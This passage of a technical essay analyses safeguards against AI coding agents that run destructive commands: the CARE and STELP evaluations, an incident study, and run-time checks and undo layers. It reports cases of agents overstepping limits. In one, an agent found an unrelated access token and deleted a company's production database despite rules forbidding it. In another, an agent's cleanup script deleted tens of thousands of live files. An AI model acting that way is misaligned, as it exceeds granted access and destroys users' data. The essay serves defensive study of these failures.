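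CARE sends each remaining borderline command to the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B, along with the total, the rules that matched and an instruction to block if uncertain. The model classified the `rsync` command as safe, so it ran. Neither the model nor the rest of CARE receives the user's request.

### The test on 549 commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. Most of the dangerous commands came from two public collections of simulated attacks, and most of the harmless ones from a collection that pairs Bash commands with English descriptions.

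| Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| Full CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

Full CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked three harmless ones. The language model judging alone caught 148 and blocked 37 harmless ones. Both used Qwen3-Coder-30B, so CARE's advantage doesn't come from a better model.

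The model contributed little to CARE. Of the 549 commands, 117 were borderline, and CARE's further check settled 94 of those. The model evaluated the other 23 and changed the outcome for three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. With so few changes, the improvement in the false-positive rate could be due to chance. Almost all the delay falls on the commands sent to the model. The median command took 0.24 ms, but about one in a hundred took 50 ms or more.

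CARE's detection rate fell to 42.27% when the researchers switched off the meaning score. It was 52.73% without the location score and 60.91% without the patterns, so CARE relies on more than matching known patterns.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler methods. The pattern list has only 22 entries, while several commercial agents have more than 100 rules. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might judge commands better, though perhaps more slowly. The researchers also tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands from the same sources as the test commands, which probably helped it.

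The 26 commands labelled destructive are the most relevant to accidental data loss. CARE caught 23 of them and the language model alone caught 22, so CARE's overall lead comes mainly from other kinds of danger, such as password theft. With only 26 cases and approximate labels, a difference of one command doesn't show that either is better at catching destructive commands.

#### Moving the threshold

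The lower threshold decides how much suspicion CARE tolerates. This table shows what happens when it changes, for the version without the language model, which blocks every borderline command:

| Lower threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% |

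The false-positive rate jumps from 1.82% to 23.10% when the threshold drops from 0.15 to 0.10. Liu and colleagues don't explain the jump, but it may come from CARE's weights. CARE gives any program it doesn't recognise a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the total. Programs that use the network, such as `curl`, add 0.12. If nothing else about these commands is suspicious, CARE lets them run at a threshold of 0.15 but blocks them at 0.10.

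Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept the threshold at 0.15 but doubled the weight on meaning to 0.6, which raises the two contributions to 0.21 and 0.24. The detection and false-positive rates were again exactly 96.82% and 23.10%. The extra detections therefore seem to come from blocking whole groups of commands, with little ability to pick out the dangerous ones within a group.

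### When most commands are harmless

In the test, 40% of the commands were dangerous. The share is presumably far lower when an agent does ordinary work, although nobody has a reliable figure. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100 of 10,000 commands (1%) are dangerous. Full CARE would stop about 76 of them and miss 24. It would also block 0.91% of the 9,900 harmless commands, or about 90, so only about 76 of its 166 blocks would be correct.

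| Version of CARE | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| Without the language model | 76 | 24 | 180 | 30% |
| Without the language model, threshold 0.10 | 97 | 3 | 2,287 | 4% |

If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, about one block in 13 by full CARE would be right.

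These estimates use the false-positive rate from the main test. On three further sets of harmless commands, full CARE blocked between 8% and 13%. The higher rate is partly by design, because some of those commands contain words that look dangerous, such as an `rm` that clears temporary files. But agents routinely run commands like that. At a rate of 8.13%, CARE would block about 800 harmless commands out of 10,000 instead of 90.

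A false block may do little harm, since the agent can try another command. The researchers gave an agent 300 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each. It completed 65.33% of them both with full CARE and with no guard, and CARE blocked only four commands. When a language model judged every command, it blocked the agent 176 times, and the agent completed 57.67% of the tasks. CARE's false alarms therefore did little harm in this test, at least when the agent handled them without interrupting a person.

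The 24 missed commands are harder to assess because a detection rate counts all dangerous commands equally, whether they change the permissions on a log file or erase the home directory. A user who cares mostly about lost files needs to know which dangerous commands a guard misses.

### Attack commands written by a language model

The main test used commands from existing collections. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts describing attacks and collected 600 commands it wrote. They ran the commands in isolated containers and counted a command as harmful if the guard let it through and it ran successfully.

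| Guard | Commands blocked | Commands that passed and ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.83% |
| 22 regular expressions | 8.17% | 72.67% |
| Language model judging every command | 42.67% | 51.33% |
| Full CARE | 38.67% | 52.50% |
| CARE without the language model | 54.00% | 37.33% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 71.83% | 26.33% |

Even without a guard, about a quarter of the attack commands failed. CARE's static checks halved the share that succeeded, but the language model then allowed many borderline commands that those checks alone would have blocked, so about 90 more attack commands ran successfully. In the main test, the model had not allowed any dangerous commands.

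The researchers suggest that the judge was lenient because the same model had written the attacks, so the commands resembled what it would write itself. They call this plausible but leave testing it with different models to later work. Their other results don't settle the question. Granite Guardian let fewer attacks through, but it also blocked 46% of the harmless commands in the main test. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta that is also unrelated to Qwen, let 70% of the attack commands run. Qwen may be a poor judge of unfamiliar commands, whoever wrote them.

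Adding a second judge made the guard weaker under either explanation. CARE uses the language model mainly to release harmless commands, which helps when nearly every command is harmless. Blocking all borderline commands would be safer when an agent reads text from strangers that might contain planted instructions, though it would cause more false alarms. The test is less informative about accidents, since all 600 commands came from requests to do harm.

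### A study of agents that damaged files

To study what goes wrong outside the laboratory, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about agents' misuse of files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. In 158 cases the agent had done harm. Another 49 were demonstrations of an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

Failures in the agent software around the model contributed to 218 of the 290 cases. In 147 of these, an existing protection failed. The researchers sorted those failures into overlapping groups:

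- In 77 cases, the agent's rules covered its built-in file tools but not its shell commands.
- In 52 cases, a filter judged a command by its text and missed what it would do to files.
- In 41 cases, a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or left important files exposed.

They conclude that filters on command strings are unreliable because these filters check a command's text rather than its effects on files. Many different commands can delete the same file, and one command can have very different effects depending on its arguments and environment. For example, the Steam updater's `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` has the same text whether it removes one program or every file the user owns.

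The sample can't show how often filters fail, because people report an agent that erased their files, but hardly anyone reports a command that a filter stopped. An agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers first labelled 100 reports themselves and reviewed its work on the rest. The argument about text and effects doesn't depend on these counts, and it also applies to parts of CARE. CARE resolves file paths and follows links, so it partly accounts for where a command acts, but it doesn't simulate what the command will do there.

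The study also suggests which mistakes static analysis could catch. The model took a wrong action in 130 cases, some of which involved more than one kind of error. In 76 it pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 50 it went beyond what the user wanted. Only 27 involved incorrect use of a tool, such as an attempt to delete a file named `~` that deleted the home directory instead. SaSh and CARE are best suited to this last kind of error. They can't identify a wrong goal unless the resulting command is itself dangerous.

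Much of the damage also occurs inside the project, where CARE's location score is always zero. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope the researchers could determine, 58% affected the project itself, and the other 42% affected system files, personal files or secrets outside it. Raising the location score for the project would make CARE treat commands as riskier in the folder where an agent does most of its legitimate work.

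Many agents leave the hard cases to the user, but this often fails too. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't give the user enough information to decide sensibly. Constant prompts encourage people to approve everything, so a guard that sends each borderline command to a person needs a very low false-positive rate.

### Restricting the language instead of judging each command

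A guard can accept only code built from permitted parts, instead of looking for danger in arbitrary code. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) does this for Python programs written by language models. It parses a program into a syntax tree and checks the tree against a list of permitted language features, functions and packages. It then translates the program into a guarded version, which it runs one statement at a time, with limits on running time and on calls to outside tools.

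Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless solutions to programming exercises and 470 unsafe variants. A language model had inserted the faults, such as endless loops or attempts to read system files, and people had checked the results. STELP stopped all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a pattern-based scanner from Meta, stopped 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. In a separate speed test, STELP added 0.19 ms to the median program and 4.93 ms on average, though one program took an extra 520 ms.

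The perfect score is largely due to how the researchers built the list of permitted features. They wrote it by hand, giving the harmless test programs the minimum they needed to run. Most of the unsafe programs then failed because they called a function or loaded a package that wasn't on the list. A company whose agents perform a few known tasks could prepare a similar list. A general coding agent may need almost any program on the machine, so its list would have to be much longer or it would constantly block the agent.

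When STELP rejects a program, a second language model generates an explanation of the problem for the model that wrote it. About 90% of the programs in the researchers' test were repaired within two attempts. But some violations are detected only during execution, after earlier statements have run. Stopping the program then doesn't restore any files those statements deleted.

STELP doesn't handle shell scripts, and a restricted grammar alone would do little to make them safe. `rm -rf "$target"` uses only basic shell features, so any useful grammar would permit it. A shell version would have to replace `rm` with a function that checks the final path at the moment of deletion and refuses anything outside an agreed folder. The translation would also exclude some useful scripts. For example, CoLiS's translator rejected 23% of Debian's installation scripts.

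Such a translator would have helped with the four-line script that reproduced the August accident, because it would have replaced both of its deletions. The model had put a safeguard on one and then used plain `rm` for the cleanup.

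## What cannot be known before a script runs, and the safeguards that take over

A replacement for `rm` that checks the final file path has an advantage over an analyser that reads the script beforehand, because it runs after the shell has expanded the command. Some of the facts that determine what a script deletes don't exist until then. Others already exist on the disk, on a remote server or in the user's mind, but not in the script.

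### Code that does not exist yet

The command `eval` runs text as code:

```
action="rm -r"
eval "$action /tmp/job"
eval "$action $1"
```

An analyser can assemble the whole command in the second line before the script starts, but the command in the third line depends on the argument the caller passes. If `$1` is `/tmp/job; date`, the shell deletes the folder and then runs `date`, so an argument can add commands as well as change the target. SaSh follows `eval` only when it has the full text, and Lazarek and colleagues apply the same limit to `.`, which runs another file's contents in the current shell.

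For `.`, the text in question is a file name. SaSh has the full name in `. ./settings.sh`, but not in `. "$HOME/.jobrc"`, because it treats `HOME` as an unknown. On the user's own machine, an analyser that starts with the real value of `HOME`, as Shseer can, could open the file and continue the analysis inside it. Even that fails when the script writes the file first:

```
sed 's/TARGET/cache/' template > step.sh
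. ./step.sh
```

The name `step.sh` is known before the script runs, but the file's contents depend on what `sed` prints. If an older `step.sh` is still in the directory, the analyser might examine the wrong code. It is best to avoid such constructions, which few generated scripts need. A checker can prompt the model to write the commands out directly, or pause the script at the `eval` and analyse the text once it is complete.

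Downloaded scripts raise the same problem. In their 2025 paper, Lazarek and colleagues suggest placing a checker between the download and the shell:

```
curl sw.com/up.sh | verify --no-RW ~/mine | sh
```

The option forbids the downloaded script to read or change anything in `~/mine`. The proposed `verify` would check what it can by static analysis, tell the user about possible effects, and add run-time checks for the rest. It would have to withhold the script until the download is complete, because `sh` runs each command as soon as it has read it. A user can already get part of this protection by saving the download to a file, analysing it and running that copy. Downloading the script again after the check would remove the protection, because the server could send something different.

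Programs in other languages are a different case, because the code may be right there in the script:

```
python3 -c 'import shutil; shutil.rmtree("/tmp/job")'
```

Suppose a shell command passes `python3` a piece of code that deletes `/tmp/job` and everything in it. A shell analyser treats that code as a single text argument. If SaSh has no specification for `python3`, it treats the command as having no effect. Catching the deletion requires a second analyser for Python, or a restricted translator such as STELP. A compiled program may have no source code available, which leaves only trial runs in a sandbox.

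### Signals and overlapping commands

SaSh also omits code that can run at unpredictable moments. A script can use `trap` to register commands for when the user presses Ctrl-C, which sends the signal `INT`. In this invented example, `next_job` stands for a program that prints the name of a new build folder:

```
base=/tmp/builds
trap 'rm -rf "$base/$job"; exit 1' INT
job=$(next_job)
```

If the user presses Ctrl-C after the last line, the shell deletes one unfinished build, but if `next_job` is still running, `job` is empty and the shell deletes every build in the folder.

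An engine would have to simulate the trap after every command to cover all such cases. It could do less work by simulating the trap when the script registers it and again after each line that changes a variable the trap uses. That would find this bug, because `job` has no value when the script registers the trap. Writing `${job:?}` in the trap would prevent the deletion.

Background commands can also cause trouble. The `&` at the end of a line tells the shell to continue without waiting for the command to finish:

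```
tar -cf /tmp/notes.tar /tmp/notes &
rm -rf /tmp/notes
```

The second line can delete the notes before `tar` has copied them. SaSh simulates the two commands one after the other, so in its model the archive is complete before the deletion begins. Changing the second line to `wait $! && rm -rf /tmp/notes` fixes the script, because the shell then waits for `tar` and deletes the folder only if the archive succeeded. A linter could recommend this change whenever a deletion follows a background command that uses the same files.

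### Where a file path leads

In September 2026, an agent in Claude Code deleted 48,218 files that a developer was still using. This account relies on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to TechRadar, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly.

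The eleventh required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the project's own script could not refresh the existing mirror, so the agent wrote a cleanup script to delete it. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led back to the live project. The cleanup script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds.

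The script did have a safeguard. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote the script in Python and meant it not to follow symbolic links, but a junction is not a symbolic link. According to TechRadar, the safeguard protected the junctions themselves but not the directories below them. Both accounts could be right if one part of the script protected the junctions and another part, which listed their contents, treated them as ordinary folders. Python has had a separate test for junctions, `os.path.isjunction`, since version 3.12.

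Nobody could have worked out from the script's text where the junctions led, because Windows stores a junction's destination on the disk. The same thing can happen on Unix-like systems:

```
rm -rf /tmp/mirror/data/*
```

This line empties `/tmp/mirror/data` if that path is an ordinary directory, but if somebody has already run `ln -s /tmp/live /tmp/mirror/data`, the path is a symbolic link and the line empties `/tmp/live` instead. Lazarek and colleagues include such aliases among the harder problems for static analysis, since any number of file paths can refer to the same location.

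An agent usually writes its script on the machine where the script will run, so a checker can look at the disk. On Linux, `find /tmp/mirror -type l` lists the symbolic links in the mirror, and `realpath` shows where each one leads. A similar check on the Windows machine would have found 614 junctions that led outside the mirror. A trial run that printed each file instead of deleting it would also have revealed the problem, because it would have listed 55,550 files, more than seven times as many as the mirror contained.

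The checker should resolve each location through the operating system instead of reusing the script's test for links, which is the part that failed. It also has to detect the deletion beforehand, but a command such as `python cleanup.py` doesn't show that it will delete anything. A sandbox that makes the live project read-only would have prevented the damage without analyzing the script.

### Changes between the check and the run

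A disk check is valid only for the moment it runs. Suppose a checker finds that `/tmp/job` is an ordinary directory, but a second later another program replaces it with a link to the user's photos. When the script then runs `rm -rf /tmp/job/*`, it deletes the photos. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. An attacker can cause one on purpose, but it can also happen by accident when several agents work on the same disk.

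One safeguard is to repeat the check as late as possible. Lasn's *Agent Git worktrees eat your disk; residue-cli clears safe ones* describes a tool he wrote to clean up after coding agents. Each of his agents works in its own git worktree, a separate copy of a project's files, and the copies accumulate. The tool checks every worktree and prints a plan. After the user types `yes`, it repeats all the checks immediately before each removal and skips any worktree that has changed since the plan. If it can't complete a check, it keeps the worktree.

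The tool is so cautious that, on one of Lasn's own projects, it judged none of the 14.8 GB of worktrees safe to delete. In at least one case, the only obstacle was a directory the tool did not recognise, which the user could mark as safe. He also found a gap in the check made by git's own removal command. The command won't remove a worktree with unsaved changes, but it doesn't count files that the project tells git to ignore, so it deleted a settings file called `.env` without warning.

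Repeating a check shortens the gap between the check and the deletion but doesn't close it. A program can close it by opening the directory, then inspecting it and deleting its files through the same file descriptor. If somebody then puts a link at the directory's old path, the deletion still affects the directory that the program inspected.

The script itself can also change. A guard might read `cleanup.sh`, approve it, and then allow `sh cleanup.sh` after another process has edited the file. The guard can prevent this by running a private copy of the text it approved.

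### Deletions the user may or may not want

Suppose that an analyser had the complete code and an exact picture of the disk, and that nothing could change before the run. It could predict every deletion and still have no way to tell which ones were mistakes. Consider this script:

```
ls "$1"
rm -r "$1"
```

If its name is `clear-job`, the script is correct. If its name is `list-job`, the second line is a terrible bug.

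SaSh missed only one bug in its benchmark, the `--print-debs` bug in `debootstrap`. As in `list-job`, a command that should only print a list also deletes the directory the user named. The script has 602 lines of code, and SaSh was still analysing it when the 60-second limit expired. More time would not have helped, because such a deletion breaks none of SaSh's rules.

A checker could let a script delete files it created but prompt the user before it deletes anything older. This rule would prompt the user if `debootstrap` were about to delete an existing directory, but it would also do so unnecessarily every time somebody ran `clear-job`. During an agent's session, one prompt about a named folder is easier to tolerate than a warning about every script that deletes its argument.

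Users can also express what they want through examples. The design for *NaSh* would let them supply inputs and expected results, and the system would test every new version of the code against these. For `list-job`, one example in which the folder should still exist afterwards would be enough to expose the bug.

### A database deleted by one request

Some of the most damaging deletions involve no files on the user's machine. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) summarises the account that the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

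The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment (a separate version of the service for testing), it encountered a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent then sent a single `curl` request, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

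Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that Crane said both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules prohibited such actions. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that when he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion did affect more than staging.

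These two invented commands show why static analysis of files would have been no use:

```
curl "$API" -d '{"query": "{ notes { id } }"}'
curl "$API" -d '{"query": "mutation { deleteNote(id: 7) { id } }"}'
```

The first command requests a list of notes from a server, and the second deletes one. Both use the same program and address, and neither changes a local file. A correct specification of what `curl` does to local files would therefore not cover the deletion. An analyser could look for words such as `mutation` and `delete` in the request if the script contains the request's text. But even if it concluded that the command deletes volume 7, only Railway's records would show whether volume 7 held test data or the company's bookings. A careful checker would therefore send a read-only request to the provider first to find out which environments use the volume.

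*NaSh* proposes to ask the user before any request of this kind. Encryption hides the content of requests from a monitor that watches the operating system, so the design would allow requests only through approved tools such as `curl`, whose arguments are visible. It would also track which local files supplied the data in each request. This tracking is meant to stop private data from leaking, but in the PocketOS case it could also have shown that the token came from a file unrelated to the task.

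The prompt would include an explanation from the service's documentation. This could have been decisive for PocketOS, because Financial Express notes that Railway's documentation said wiping a volume also deletes its backups. To reduce the number of prompts, the system would postpone each request and everything that depends on it, run the rest of the script, and then ask about all the postponed requests together. In one data-analysis script, this would turn four prompts into one.

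### Checking commands after word expansion

Many of these unknowns are resolved shortly before a command runs. Lazarek and colleagues therefore propose a run-time monitor that stops a script when it is about to do something dangerous. Such a check fits naturally between word expansion and the start of the command, when the arguments are complete.

A hybrid analysis combines this with the methods that work beforehand. For the Steam updater, it could proceed as follows:

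1. Static analysis finds that `STEAMROOT` may be empty when the script reaches `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`.
2. The checker replaces `rm` on that line with a guarded version.
3. When the script runs, the shell expands the line and passes the finished arguments to the guarded version.
4. The guarded version either deletes the files or stops the script.

Here is a simple guarded version for an installation in `/opt/steam`:

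```
checked_rm() {
  for arg in "$@"; do
    case "$arg" in -*) continue ;; esac
    case "$(realpath "$arg")" in
      /opt/steam/*) ;;
      *) echo "Refused: $arg" >&2; exit 1 ;;
    esac
  done
  rm "$@"
}
```

The loop skips options such as `-rf`. For every other argument, it finds the real location and stops the script if that location is outside `/opt/steam`. If `STEAMROOT` is empty, the arguments are `-rf`, `/bin`, `/etc` and so on, so the function stops the script at `/bin`, before it deletes anything. It also stops the script from deleting the contents of `/opt/steam/data` if that path is a link to a folder outside `/opt/steam`. A version for general use would need to handle file names that begin with a hyphen, which this one skips.

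The detailed monitor in the 2025 paper checks the data that commands pass to one another. A command called `monitor` would wrap a program whose output the analyser can't predict and check that output against what the next command expects. In the faulty repair that looked for `^desc` in the system's description, a monitor could have stopped the script when the pipeline produced no text, before `rm` used the empty result.

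Both kinds of check take time whenever they run, and they find a fault only when the script reaches it. A script might work for six hours and then stop at its last line, or stop after moving half of a folder's files. The monitor prevents the next bad command but does not undo the earlier ones. It also needs a rule about what is dangerous, so, like SaSh, it would not recognise the bug in `list-job`. `checked_rm` covers only calls to `rm`, so stopping the Python script that went through the junctions would require a monitor that intercepts deletions at the operating-system level.

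Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents a hybrid check for shell scripts would prevent. However, the organisers of a tutorial at POPL, a programming languages conference held in Rennes in January 2026, planned for participants to build their own hybrid analysis for catastrophic `rm` bugs.

### Running commands in layers

If a bad command gets past every check, the remaining protection is to undo it. *NaSh* would run each generated command in a sandbox that keeps enough information to do this. It would start from the overlay file system, which container systems such as Docker already use.

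An ordinary overlay puts a command's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files alone. If the command deletes `old.log`, the layer records the deletion, but the file remains on the underlying disk. The user can then commit the layer, which applies the changes to the disk, or discard it to cancel them. This works well for a quick trial, and the tool `try` already does it for shell commands.

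An overlay is less suitable for everyday use. Other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, and after that the user can't undo them. If users put off deciding whether to commit, the layers pile up, and the system may have to search all of them to open one file. Changes to special files that control the running system have no effect inside an overlay.

An inverse overlay does the opposite. It changes the real files immediately and saves the old versions in a layer. The table follows two files through two commands:

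| Event | `notes.txt` on disk | `old.log` on disk | Saved in layer 1 | Saved in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | version A | present | | |
| Command 1 edits the notes and deletes the log | version B | gone | version A of the notes, and the log | |
| Command 2 edits the notes | version C | gone | version A of the notes, and the log | version B of the notes |
| The user restores only the log | version C | present | version A of the notes | version B of the notes |

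Programs always see the current files, and opening a file takes no longer after a hundred commands than after one, because the system reads the layers only to undo changes. Committing a command discards its layer. Aborting it copies its saved files back. The user can do either without undoing later commands, and can also restore some of a command's files and keep its other changes.

#### Conflicts and disk space

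Undoing an old command can overwrite newer work. If the user now aborted command 1 completely, version A of the notes would replace version C. *NaSh* suggests giving each file a version number so that the system can warn the user. Some conflicts are harder to detect. If one command installs a software package and a later one installs a second package that needs it, undoing only the first command leaves the second package broken, even though the two commands may have changed different files. To find such a dependency, the system would need a record of every file each program reads, as well as support from the programs themselves.

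The other drawback is that a deleted file still takes up disk space until the user commits the layer, so a script meant to free space on a full disk frees nothing at first. The design lets the system commit the oldest layers automatically when the layers exceed a limit. This could remove the user's last copy of a file before anyone notices it is missing. The risk is greatest after a large deletion, because the saved files fill the available space.

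Saved versions are also useless if the next command can delete them. In the junction incident, the script destroyed most of the project's git history along with the files. Centrum.cz reports that Git still had a list of 7,221 file paths, but not their contents. Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the database, so one request deleted both. An inverse overlay would have to store its layers where the sandboxed commands cannot access them. It could then have restored all 48,218 files, if the disk had enough room to keep them.

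#### Effects that a layer can't reverse

File layers cannot undo a message the agent has sent or a database it has deleted on another machine. *NaSh* would block such effects by default by running commands in separate Linux namespaces, which cut them off from the network and from other running programs. The user could lift these restrictions, but only in full, so a command that needs to download one file would gain access to the whole internet. An agent that manages servers needs the network for most of its work, so somebody at PocketOS would probably have lifted the restriction.

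Only the service that receives a request can undo it. Under the proposed design, services would offer an undo operation for each action and state its limits, such as a deadline. If one request triggers several others, the earliest deadline would apply to all of them. Some actions would remain partly or wholly irreversible. A cloud company might delete a server that an agent ordered by mistake but still charge for it, and nobody can recall private data after it has leaked.

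Railway similarly delays deletion. After the incident, it extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before permanently deleting data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS did not have this protection, and Crane initially had only a three-month-old backup, but he and Railway later said that the data had been restored, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). A token that could change only domain names would have prevented the deletion.

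### Why generated code still helps

An agent could control a computer without writing scripts, by moving the mouse or making requests directly to the operating system. *NaSh* argues against this because the user would find it hard to understand or repeat what the agent did. A language model may respond differently to the same request on another day, but a saved script still contains the same commands, although their effects can vary with the state of the machine. A person with some programming experience can also correct the script by hand.

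The design's main argument for generated code is that other programs can analyse it, or at least the branches and loops that connect its commands, before it runs. But an analysis is valid only for the exact text that was checked. When a user asks for a small correction, the model may rewrite much of the script, so the checker must analyse each new version from scratch.

*NaSh* is a design paper and gives no measurements. It sets low overhead as a goal for its inverse overlays but doesn't report how much they would slow down real commands or how often users would notice a mistake in time to undo it.

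The table compares what each safeguard can do about the limits in this section. "Undo" means inverse overlays unless the entry mentions a provider.

| Limit | Analysis beforehand | Check at run time | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in `eval` or another file | only if the full text is available | yes, once the text is complete | yes, for local files |
| Downloaded script | yes, if the user saves it first and runs the same copy | yes | yes, for local files |
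| Program in another language | needs an analyser for that language | only through the operating system | yes, for local files |
| Signals and background commands | possible, but SaSh leaves them out | can stop deletions outside an allowed folder, but not those that merely come too early | yes |
| Links and junctions | only with access to the disk | yes, by finding the real location | yes |
| Changes after the check | no | mostly, though a short gap may remain | yes |
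| Deletion the user didn't want | can list the deletion, but not judge it | only by asking the user | yes, if the user notices before the commit |
| Request to a remote service | rarely | can block it or ask the user | only if the provider supports it |
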